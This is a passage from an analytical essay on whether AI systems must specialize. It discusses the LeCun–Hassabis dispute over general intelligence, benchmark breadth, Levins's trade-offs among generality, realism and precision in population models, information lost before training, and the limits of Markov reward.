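*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author, 2026) goes further than Chollet and argues against calling such abilities general at all. It starts from the claim that humans are specialists. People call humans general either because an average educated adult can do so many things or because humans can train for almost any job, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues find both reasons circular because they measure generality against a list of things humans do. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world, so humans find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers.

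The main example for this view is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Programs that are not especially difficult to write can beat him, so he is good at chess only compared with other people. This is weaker evidence against human generality than it looks, because generality is about the range of things someone can learn, and Carlsen's losses only show how well he does one of them. He was still able to learn chess, even though evolution did not prepare him for it.

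The second part of the argument is about resources. If a system spreads a finite energy budget over more and more tasks, the share for each task shrinks towards zero, and a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it on those. Goldfeder and colleagues connect this with the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all possible problems.

The budget argument works only if the tasks have little in common. A child who learns to read doesn't have to learn again for every new book. Goldfeder and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that training on several tasks together helps when the tasks share structure and hurts when they compete for a model's capacity. The argument also assumes that a system commits resources to each task in advance, but an adaptable system can wait until a task arrives. Still, if every unrelated task requires some minimum amount of resources,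 a finite budget covers only finitely many of them. A larger budget covers more, so the limit is specific to each model.

Goldfeder and colleagues say they accept Sutton's bitter lesson. With more computation, engineers need to know less about proteins to build a program that predicts their structures, but the program still gains from working only on proteins. They also cite models that send each query to a specialized group of parameters as a sign that breadth depends on specialization inside the model. That may be so, but the user still gets a single system that handles everything, so defenders of general models can cite the same design.

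They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement goal. A system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They prefer this to Legg and Hutter's definition, which they consider infeasible, and to definitions based on human abilities, which they consider too narrow to be called "general".

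Their goal is at least as broad as the human-level definitions they reject, because it requires the ability to acquire every human skill, while those definitions require the skills themselves. They also acknowledge that they leave "useful" undefined. Speed is a less clear measure than they suggest. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and cooking in a year, and another does the reverse. To say which adapts faster overall, someone has to decide how much each task counts. Legg and Hutter had the same problem with the choice of reference machine.

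### Whether brains and models are general in Turing's sense

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis replied on X to LeCun's podcast remarks. He wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree around what it is learning, but argued that a general architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and AI foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses) as "approximate Turing Machines". LeCun had also said that humans are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. Hassabis thought it more remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

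Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the Turing-machine claim is irrelevant even if it is true. Real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

A small example shows how both sides can be right. Ten yes-or-no questions can be answered in 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1024, or about 10^308, possible rules for turning those answers into a single yes or no. Most of these rules have no description much shorter than the full list of 1,024 results. Nobody could know more than a tiny fraction of them, yet anyone with a sheet of paper could learn any one by copying out its list. This fits both Hassabis's claim that any task can be learned with a large enough budget and LeCun's claim that every budget leaves out most tasks. Together, the claims describe a per-model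 limit.

With 300 questions, however, the list would have about 10^90 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no memory that could exist would hold it. But nearly all of these rules have no pattern, and it's hard to see why anyone would want to learn them.

Generality in Turing's sense is also very easy to achieve. The chip in a washing machine could run any program if it had unlimited storage, so the property doesn't distinguish a brain from a simple device. Learning requires finding the right program from data, which is much harder than running one. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran adds that a universal machine usually imitates another machine much more slowly than the original runs. If intelligence includes responding in time, the imitation may be much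 less intelligent.

Hassabis's remark about chess and aircraft is the better argument because it is based on what people have done with the limited brains they actually have. Those achievements show that human brains can adapt to tasks far beyond the ones that shaped them.

### Tests of human breadth

Using human breadth as the standard avoids infinite lists of tasks, but someone still has to choose which tasks to test. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare the usual choices to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world, but its rooms follow no system, one holds only carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They discuss claims of general ability in vision or language, and expressly set artificial general intelligence (AGI) aside.

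One of their cases is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators described as an attempt to map the whole world of objects. An analysis of the 2011 version traced 45% of the images to the United States and only about 1% each to China and India. Another case is GLUE, a set of tests of general language understanding. Its makers collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing. GLUE covers only English and doesn't test pragmatics, the way context affects what a sentence conveys. Microsoft nevertheless called a model's better-than-human score on GLUE's successor a milestone towards general AI.

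Average scores are also a problem because the accuracy a system needs depends on the task. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's point that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. They argue that adding more tests wouldn't make a benchmark complete, and recommend testing clearly defined tasks and closely analyzing a system's errors.

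Choosing the tasks at random would not solve the problem either, because nobody has a list of all language tasks to draw from. This limits what tests can prove, but it is not evidence about what models can do.

In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that language models have already reached human-level generality. They agree that no single test is definitive, so they rely on accumulated evidence. They start from the common idea of general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest revolutionary discoveries. They judge that leading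 models meet the lower two, which is more than anyone demands of an individual person. They call the view that even humans lack general intelligence coherent, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI, so they don't answer LeCun.

Several philosophers criticized the commentary on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that it defines general intelligence by what humans can do but dismisses the requirement of a body as biased towards humans. Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough lookup table could produce all the right answers without being intelligent, so how a system produces its answers matters. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the commentary for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

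Hassabis, the best-known defender of general intelligence, sets a higher bar for AGI than Chen and his co-authors. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that he defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. In January 2026 Hassabis said that AI systems were "nowhere near" it, and listed learning from a few examples and continual learning among the gaps.

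### Which disagreements are about words

The disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is mostly verbal, since little of it remains if neither can use the word "general." Both accept that finite systems specialize, and neither denies that people learn many things that evolution did not prepare them for. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that their own argument is semantic. They answer that the name of a field's goal affects what researchers try to build, and that a belief in human generality has led some to aim only at imitating humans. That is a reasonable argument for a different name, but it doesn't imply a different result in any experiment.

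Hassabis and the *Nature* commentary also differ largely over where to set the threshold. Someone could accept both that a model wins olympiad medals and that it does not match Einstein. The commentary's dispute with Chollet is similar. Chen and his co-authors agree with Chollet that language models need far more examples than children do to learn a concept, but they deny that this affects intelligence, since a chess master who needed ten years plays as well as one who needed one. Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent.

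But the choice of definition involves a factual question. A slow learner can study millions of recorded chess games, but many tasks offer only a few examples, and it may never become good at those. Experiments can show whether scaling can make up for poor learning efficiency on such tasks. Maudlin and a defender of behavioural tests, however, could agree on every fact about his lookup table and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Chollet's measure would rate the table badly without examining its internal workings, because its makers supplied all its skill.

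LeCun's forecast about language models does not depend on the choice of terms. According to Kahn, LeCun said at Davos that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, because such systems can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Hassabis thought one or two more breakthroughs might be enough. If there were an agreed list of physical tasks, such as cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen, a particular system could refute LeCun's forecast by completing them.

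Whether specialists win, at least with equal resources, is also a question of fact. The ARC-AGI scores of Claude Opus 5 and Cognizant's small network don't test this, because Opus 5 almost certainly had vastly more data and computation. A fair test would give a specialist and a broad model the same budget and compare them on the specialist's task. The outcome should depend on how much that task has in common with everything else the broad model learns.

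## The case from science that general models lose precision or detail

Scientists who write models by hand also have to choose between specialized and general models. In the 1960s, population biologists disagreed about how much a single model should include to explain how communities of species change in number and evolve at the same time. Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that biologists want models to be general, realistic and precise, but that no model can maximize all three.

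### The model that includes everything

Levins called the most ambitious option the "brute force" approach. A biologist would write a model that mirrors the real community one to one, using perhaps 100 simultaneous equations, then measure hundreds of parameters, solve the equations and compare the results with nature.

Levins had three objections. First, there are too many parameters to measure, and some would each take a lifetime to measure. Second, nobody can solve the equations on paper, and even the good computers of 1966 could not handle them. Third, even if someone found a general solution, it would be an enormous expression of sums and products of parameters that would mean nothing to a human reader.

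Some of these objections have held up better than others. Computers now handle far more than 100 equations. Measurement is still hard, although a training procedure can fit billions of parameters to data without anyone measuring each one. The third objection matters much less to someone who only wants a forecast than to someone who wants to understand the community.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, argued that modellers usually begin with the variables they know best, so later additions are often harder to measure. An epidemic model, for example, may eventually need to include the behaviour of medical bureaucracies. Many complicated models also magnify small errors in their parameters. He also observed that the very large models of ecosystems, epidemics and the world economy had not been conspicuously more precise than simpler ones. That was a judgment about the models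 of 1993, and it doesn't show that large models must fail.

### Three ways to simplify

If biologists have to simplify, they have to decide what to give up. Levins saw his colleagues doing this in three ways.

Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They kept only the parameters that affect the short-term behaviour of the organism they studied, measured these fairly accurately, and used a computer to make precise, testable predictions. Such a model might forecast one cod stock well but be useless for another.

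Most physicists who moved into biology gave up realism. They used equations such as Vito Volterra's, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey affect each other. These equations give exact results and apply to a wide range of species, but they omit time lags, the physical condition of the animals, and the effect of crowding on a species' own growth. The physicists saw these omissions as similar to leaving friction out of a model of motion. They hoped the errors would be small or cancel out, and that any mismatch with nature would suggest what to add next.

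Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision. Their models were often graphs, which assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, or that a curve bends a certain way. Such a model might predict the direction in which island species differ from mainland species, but not the size of the difference. Levins accepted this because he cared more about qualitative results in the long run.

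He later said he had never meant the list to be complete. Some modellers give up two of the three qualities for the third, and they also care whether a model is manageable and easy to understand.

### Whether an extra term can improve everything

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober denied that the trade-off was necessary. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, defined the qualities so that they could compare models directly. One model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. They then compared two equations for the growth of a population:

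$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{dN}{dt}=rN+\alpha N^2$$

N is the size of the population and dN/dt is how fast it changes. The growth rate r is births minus deaths per individual, and α is the effect of crowding, which is usually negative. Setting α to zero turns the second equation into the first, so the second covers every case the first does and more. It also includes crowding, a real influence that the first leaves out. Once someone fills in the numbers, both equations give exact predictions. The extra term therefore seems to add generality and realism without losing precision.

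Levins replied that he had said biologists cannot maximize all three qualities, which still allows them to increase all three together. He pictured the models available at a given time as points filling a region on a graph of generality against realism. A poor model lies well inside the region, so it can improve in both respects. A model on the outer edge can improve in one respect only by getting worse in the other. The exception would be a rectangular region, where the model at one corner is best in both respects, but Levins thought that anyone who believed in such a region had to show that it existed. He also asked why anyone would ever stop adding terms to a model if extra terms always improved everything.

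This reply defends the claim against the counterexample but doesn't prove the claim, because nobody has measured the shape of the region. The region also contains only the models available at a particular time. Better mathematics or faster computers could expand it, and a model on the new edge might beat every model of 1966 in all three respects, though its makers would still face a trade-off.

Levins also denied that zero is just another value of α. With r at 0.5, the population levels off at 5,000 if α is −0.0001 but grows forever if α is zero. Biologists therefore test whether α differs from zero before they decide which kind of model they need. A general equation that listed every possible influence would include many terms for predators and competitors that have no effect, and someone would have to check each one. Orzack and Sober are still right that the longer equation covers both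 cases, but Levins's point is that it takes more work to use.

Adding variables does not always make a model more realistic. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is vague but realistic. If a modeller replaces "nutrients" with "zinc and magnesium", the model becomes more detailed but seriously misrepresents what plants need, because it leaves out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium.

Levins concluded that a model's realism depends on the question. The equation dN/dt = rN describes populations in general very unrealistically, but bacteriologists use it to tell species apart by applying it only to the phase of rapid growth. This view of realism is sensible, but it makes his thesis harder to test. If models can be ranked by realism only relative to a question, nobody can show that a given model lies on the edge of his region.

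Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, defends Levins by treating the trade-off as practical. Biological systems are complex and biologists have severe limitations, so biologists have to give something up, whether or not the equations themselves require it. On this view, the comparison of the two growth equations is irrelevant. But a limit that comes from biologists' own limitations might not apply to a machine. Levins himself partly blamed "a mind that can only cope with few variables at a time". Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, similarly treats another modelling trade-off as highly dependent on context rather than a strict theoretical limit.

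### A trade-off that does not depend on the modeller

In *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, Matthewson and Weisberg (2009) made the idea more exact by distinguishing three kinds of trade-off. In a strict trade-off, any increase in one quality reduces the other. In an increase trade-off, the two qualities cannot rise together, but one can rise while the other stays the same. In a Levins trade-off, both qualities may rise up to a point, but they cannot both be at their maximum.

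They also distinguished two kinds of generality. One is the number of actual targets a model fits, and the other is the number of logically possible targets it fits. A model of reproduction with three sexes might fit many possible species but no actual ones.

An example with the simpler growth equation shows why these distinctions matter. The solution of dN/dt = rN is

$$N(t)=N(0)\,e^{rt}$$

so after ten time units a population has multiplied by e to the power 10r. Suppose that a biologist studies five populations with growth rates of 0.41, 0.47, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.80, and wants to describe them with a single range for r. A range covers a population if it contains that population's growth rate.

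| Range for r | Populations covered | Predicted growth over ten time units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.495 to 0.505 (0.50 ± 0.005) | 1 | 141-fold to 156-fold |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | 3 | 110-fold to 200-fold |
| 0.41 to 0.53 | 4 | 60-fold to 200-fold |
| 0.40 to 0.60 (0.50 ± 0.10) | 4 | 55-fold to 403-fold |
| 0.41 to 0.80 | 5 | 60-fold to 2,981-fold |

The narrowest range gives a useful forecast for one population. The range of 0.50 plus or minus 0.10 covers four populations, but its highest prediction is more than seven times its lowest. Widening the range to include the fifth population makes the highest prediction about fifty times the lowest.

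Suppose the biologist narrows the range from 0.40–0.60 to 0.41–0.53. The description is more precise and still covers the same four populations, because none of them lies in the part removed. But it no longer covers a possible population with a growth rate of 0.58. Narrowing a range always excludes some possible growth rates, so precision and generality over possible targets are in a strict trade-off. Narrowing can leave the number of actual populations covered unchanged but can never raise it, so precision and generality over actual targets are in an increase trade-off. Matthewson and Weisberg find trade-offs for only these two pairings.

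The argument requires the new range to lie inside the old one. A range of 0.60 to 0.79 covers none of the five populations, while the narrower range of 0.47 to 0.53 covers three. Replacing a badly placed range can therefore make a description both more precise and more general, as Levins said of poor models.

Faster computers can't remove this trade-off, because a range has to be wider to cover populations that differ more. But the trade-off applies only when one range has to cover every population. A biologist who can tell the five populations apart could measure r in each and make five narrow predictions from the same equation, though this would give no narrow prediction for a sixth population. Whether a neural network does something similar by adjusting its output to each input is a separate question.

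### Differences between the targets

A general model loses more precision when its targets differ more. If the five growth rates had been 0.49, 0.495, 0.50, 0.505 and 0.51, one range covering them all would have given a prediction of between 134-fold and 164-fold growth. Every electron has the same mass, so physicists can give one value to many decimal places that is right for all of them.

Matthewson argues in *Generality and the limits of model-based science* that the trade-off between generality and precision has a greater effect when the things being modeled are heterogeneous, meaning that they differ in ways that matter for the question. Philosophers had mostly looked for trade-offs in the models themselves, but Matthewson thinks they also need to look at what each science studies. Population biology, on this view, has to deal with heterogeneous groups.

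He describes a second trade-off, between generality and causal detail, which arises when different mechanisms can produce the same result. For instance, a food shortage might stop one bird population from growing, while a shortage of nesting sites stops another. A model that refers only to "a limit on numbers" fits both. If a modeller specifies that the limit is food, the model explains more about the first population but no longer fits the second.

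Levins had noticed a similar loss in his own general models. He found that changes over time, patchy habitats and low food production all affect species by making their environment more uncertain, so his models could replace the three causes with a single quantity, uncertainty. But a biologist who knows only that an environment is uncertain can't tell which cause is responsible. Levins concluded that general models need to be used alongside more detailed ones that supply the missing information.

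As in Orzack and Sober's example, a modeller could put both food and nesting sites into one equation and set the irrelevant one to zero for each population. The equation would then fit both populations in full detail, provided the modeller knew which shortage affected each. Like the five separate measurements of r, this avoids the trade-off by adding information about each target.

A model can apply to many systems without applying well to them. Elliott-Graves (2022), in *What are general models about?*, describes a tension between covering more systems and fitting them well. To cover more systems, scientists keep only the factors that the systems share, but in heterogeneous systems the factors they leave out also affect the outcome. The equation dN/dt = rN applies to every population because every population has a growth rate, but it applies well only to bacteria in a laboratory, and only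 for a while. Counting the systems a model covers therefore means little without specifying how well the model must fit them.

### General models and generic models

Elliott-Graves also argues that philosophers use "general" for two different kinds of model. One example is the logistic growth equation, which ecologists usually write as

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

K is the carrying capacity, the largest number of individuals the environment can support. The equation is the second of Orzack and Sober's equations with α equal to −r/K. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed showed that it closely matched the growth of the human populations of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, and of laboratory fruit flies. Pearl came to regard it as a law of population growth. Scientists used the equation to learn about many particular populations, which makes it a general model in Elliott-Graves's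 sense.

The other example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of agents, originally pieces on a checkerboard, are scattered at random. Each agent moves unless enough of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even if 30% is enough, the board ends up with large separate areas for each kind.

Schelling's model shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they did so in Chicago. He did not base it on any city or intend it to represent one. Elliott-Graves calls such a model generic because its target is segregation in general rather than a list of actual places. It can still help people who study real cities by giving them another possible cause to look for.

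People can use the same model to study a phenomenon in the abstract and to describe actual systems. Physicists developed the Ising model to study how magnetic materials lose their magnetism above a certain temperature. It describes abrupt changes of state in the abstract, and it also fits many actual materials. Elliott-Graves attributes this fit to homogeneity, meaning that the materials share the causes that matter and their other differences have little effect. Some physicists later pointed out that the clusters in Schelling's segregation model resemble those in the Ising model. She finds the comparison insightful but sees no reason to expect the Ising model to predict what happens in a real city, where the causes vary much more.

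Her distinction also bears on the dispute between Levins and his critics. Orzack and Sober held that an equation with symbols for its parameters is more general than the same equation with numbers filled in. Elliott-Graves replies that nobody can apply the equation to an actual population until they fill in the numbers. Leaving r as a symbol extends the equation to more hypothetical populations without providing a forecast for any real one. Similarly, the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists but doesn't supply its parameters.

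This makes generic models poor evidence about breadth. A kind of model that could represent almost anything covers many possible targets, but only tests on actual targets can show how many of them it fits well.

### Whether the trade-offs call for many models

Levins concluded that a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models. Weisberg (2006), in *Forty years of 'the strategy'*, sees the 1966 article as mainly a justification for using multiple, idealized models. Levins's two main reasons for using several models were that models with different strengths suit different purposes and that a result shared by several different models is more trustworthy than a result from one.

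Levins claimed that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches, meaning they do fairly well in a wide range of conditions. Suppose that 60% of years are wet and 40% are dry, and that a species has two units of reproductive success to divide between them. A specialist that puts both units into wet years doubles in each wet year and dies out in the first dry one. A generalist that puts 1.2 units into wet years and 0.8 into dry ones grows by about 2% a year over the long run, the highest rate any split allows. But if wet and dry are patches of ground, in the same proportions, and every individual visits both kinds each year, growth depends on the average over the patches. The specialist then multiplies by 1.2 each year and the generalist by only 1.04.

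This is a simplified version of one of Levins's models. Another compares how well different body types do in two habitats, and a third follows one gene with two variants. All three models imply that uncertainty broadens the niche, although their simplifications differ. Levins called such a shared conclusion a robust theorem and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

Other results can fail when a model's assumptions change. From the logistic equation, Levins derived the claim that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations. But if predators remove a constant fraction p of the population, it settles at K(1 − p/r), where r is the growth rate and K is the carrying capacity, so a higher growth rate gives a larger population.

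Levins describes Orzack and Sober as objecting that agreement among models doesn't make their shared conclusion true if every model is false. He answered that the models share a core, such as the assumption that environments vary, and differ in their simplifications. If the conclusion follows under every admissible simplification, it follows from the core alone. If the models cover only some of the alternatives, their agreement is evidence that the core is responsible for the conclusion, and the evidence is stronger when the simplifications differ more. Observation is still needed to show that the core is true. Comparing models this way is therefore a reasonable way to find out what an assumption implies, but it can't detect an error that all the models share.

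Levins gave two arguments that trade-offs are a reason to use many models. In *The “Structure” of the “Strategy”*, Goldsby argues that a trade-off between generality and precision cannot support one of them.

The population example suggests that the trade-off between generality and precision might not give scientists a reason to compare several false models. The range from 0.40 to 0.60 is vague, but it is true of all four populations, so it contains no falsehood for other models to correct. The trade-off does give a reason to keep different models for different purposes, such as a narrow range for managing one population and a broad one for comparing four. Matthewson similarly thinks that when targets are heterogeneous, scientists need several modelling approaches to explain a phenomenon as well as possible.

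Even if many models are needed, a single system could contain them. A person can work with only a few models at a time, but a computer can store thousands, along with a rule for choosing among them. The rule would need enough information to identify the population. If the only information available were that the population was one of the five, the narrowest range certain to include the right growth rate would still be 0.41 to 0.80.

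## The case that choices made before training cap what a model can capture

A computer that stores thousands of models still needs enough information to pick the right one for each case, and people decide before training what information it will get. They choose the sensors, the categories for recording the readings, the tokens that text is split into, the labels and the training objective. Each choice leaves something out and can create a set-up limit, which a larger model would not remove.

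### Philosophers on the abstractions behind data

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a version of this argument in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. One of his examples is a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario. The map shows clearly separate islands. As the London Review of Books' *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate* explains, an aerial photograph also shows the rock under the water, which makes it much harder to say where an island ends or how many there are. Suppose three rocks stand 3 metres, 40 centimetres and 10 centimetres above the water, and a fourth lies 10 centimetres below it. A mapmaker who ignores anything under a metre draws one island, and a mapmaker with a cutoff of 20 centimetres draws two. If the water drops by 20 centimetres, all four rocks are above it. A model trained only on the first mapmaker's labels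 learns that mapmaker's cutoff along with the geography.

Brian Cantwell Smith thought early AI failed because its designers programmed it for a world full of ready-made objects with definite properties. In his view, people divide the world into objects in order to think about it and act in it. Melanie Mitchell quotes him in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* as calling this division "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise".

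He gave deep learning credit for starting at a lower level, with pixels. But according to Elliott Hauser's review, also titled *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he thought people repeat the old mistake whenever they reduce a network's rich internal state to one label or a credit score. Mitchell extends the argument to language models, which learn from text written by people who had already divided the world into categories.

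Smith's main reason for doubting that deep learning would lead to genuine intelligence was instead that he thought it lacked judgment, which requires a system to care whether its representations match the world. Lucy Keer's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) discusses his example of a computer that copies a file to a USB stick. If someone swaps the stick just before the copying starts, the computer uses the new one without detecting the change. Having the computer check serial numbers would fix this case. Smith would probably reply that the computer then has a longer description of the stick but still can't tell the stick from a description that fits it. More sensors would not answer that objection, and it's hard to say what experiment would.

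Nancy Cartwright reached a similar view of the world from physics. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that laws hold only in suitable conditions, usually where people or nature have shielded a system from interference. She borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blowing about a city square. Physics predicts the fall of a compact coin well, but nobody has a model that predicts where the banknote will land, and Cartwright sees no reason to assume that one must exist. She was not writing about machine learning, but her argument implies that data from a shielded experiment describe how a system behaves when shielded, which may differ from how it behaves otherwise.

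Mazviita Chirimuuta's *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) focuses on how scientists simplify complicated things to make them manageable. Physiologists once studied reflexes in animals whose spinal cords they had cut off from the brain, so that the same touch produced the same movement every time. Charles Sherrington, who did much of this work, called the simple reflex a "convenient, if not a probable, fiction". Chirimuuta thinks the patterns neuroscientists find are real, but that they come from the interaction between the scientist and the brain rather than revealing a plan the brain already had. Any model trained on recordings from such experiments would inherit the same simplification.

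*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues against the "theory-free ideal", the belief that machine learning can work from data alone. "Measurement cannot be total", so someone has to decide what to record. People also rely on theory, meaning any prior idea about the subject, when they formulate the problem, design the model, choose the objective and judge the results. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example. Its designers gave it related protein sequences, built the network for this one problem, and added penalties for shapes that violate the known geometry of chemical bonds.

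These four writers disagree about how serious the omissions are. Smith and Cartwright think the world is richer or less orderly than any one scheme for describing it. Chirimuuta thinks we can't know anything about the brain without simplifying it. Andrews thinks that learning from data is impossible without prior ideas and that AlphaFold succeeded because it had good ones, but this is not a claim about a ceiling. Termine, Ratti and Facchini reply in *Machine learning and theory-ladenness* that building such models is mostly independent of theories of the subject, even if some weaker kind of theory is always present. That may be true of the training procedure, since one kind of network can learn from proteins or from prices, but people still chose what to measure in each case.

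### What an omission costs

Information theory makes it possible to calculate the cost of an omission. Let X be the state of the world, Y the data a sensor records about it, and Z anything a learner computes from Y. The data-processing inequality is

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality requires that Z depend on X only through Y. It applies to a neural network of any size and to a human expert.

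Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states, A, B, C or D, so identifying the state takes 2 bits. A sensor reports A and B correctly but gives the same reading, c, for both C and D. Half the time the reading identifies the state, and half the time it leaves two equally likely states, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. On average 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, so the sensor provides 1.5 bits. The best learner is always right when the state is A or B and right half the time otherwise, for an accuracy of 75%. Even a million labelled examples would not raise this accuracy, because they would teach the learner only that c means C half the time and D half the time.

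Human eyes merge states in the same way. Pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light look identical because they have the same effect on all three kinds of colour receptor. Even a very intelligent person cannot tell them apart by eye, but anyone can do so with a prism.

The 75% figure depends on the states being equally common. If C occurs 40% of the time and D only 10%, a learner that always answers C to the reading c is right 90% of the time overall, even though it gets every D wrong.

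The ceiling may also be higher than it looks if the learner receives more than one reading. For example, if C occurs only after A and D only after B, a learner that remembers the previous reading can identify every state. This doesn't violate the inequality, because Y now includes both readings. Repeated readings also reduce the effect of noise. If the sensor distinguished C from D correctly 60% of the time, one reading would allow an accuracy of 80%, and a majority vote over 101 independent readings of the same state would raise it to about 99%. Repeated readings of the same state don't help if the sensor merges C and D completely.

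This test helps separate real omissions from changes of format. Tokenization is a change of format, because a program can turn the tokens back into the original text. A language model receives a number for "berry" and not its five letters, so it has to learn the spelling from other text, which may be difficult but which scaling can improve. Some older language models made a real omission when they replaced every rare word with one symbol for "unknown word", because no later step could recover the original word. A written transcript similarly omits the speaker's tone of voice.

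Information can also disappear in the middle of an analysis. Andrews describes a popular method for grouping cells by the activity of their genes. Researchers start with data in hundreds of thousands of dimensions, reduce them to tens and then to two, and look for clusters on the resulting flat plot. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the last reduction on a known shape. The plot hid the shape and showed groups that did not exist. No software can avoid all such distortion. At most three points on a flat page can all be equally far from one another, so a plot of ten equally different cell types has to make some pairs look closer than others.

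### Tasks that a reward cannot express

The training objective can leave things out even if the data are complete. In reinforcement learning, a designer usually conveys a task through a numerical reward after each action. Most methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed as such a reward.

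Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction. It may choose left, right, up or down, as long as it never changes. The state is the square the robot is on. A Markov reward gives a step to the right from a given square the same value whether the robot was already going right or has just turned. No such reward can therefore make the four straight-line policies better than all others. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.)

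A smaller task from the same paper requires a different action in each of two states, and a short calculation shows why it fails. Suppose that a robot alternates between two rooms and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. The reward is r₁ or r₂ in the first room and s₁ or s₂ in the second. Pressing different buttons earns r₁ + s₂ or r₂ + s₁, and pressing the same button earns r₁ + s₁ or r₂ + s₂. But

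$$(r_1+s_2)+(r_2+s_1)=(r_1+s_1)+(r_2+s_2)$$

so the two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones and can't both be larger than each of them. Giving later rewards less weight changes both sides equally.

The two rooms allow four policies, which can form 15 sets of acceptable policies. A Markov reward can express 9 of these sets if the acceptable policies must all earn the same top reward, and 13 if they only have to earn more than the others. Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all the environments, a Markov reward could not express some of the sets, and such failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

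Another of their theorems concerns generality more directly. It shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the learner will be in may then have no suitable reward to give it.

A larger learner would not solve any of these problems, since it would only maximize the same inadequate reward more exactly. But the grid task becomes easy if the designer adds the robot's last move to the state. The reward can then be 1 for repeating that move and 0 for changing it.

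### When a reward is enough

Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", also proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles whose outcomes are histories.

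Their first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two options, the goal prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
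- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a goal meets these four conditions, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility it brings. Such a reward may depend on the whole history, so a learner or designer with limited memory may be unable to calculate it. A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, that putting the same first step before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them but must not reverse it. The two-room task breaks this condition because after either button is pressed, the other becomes the better choice.

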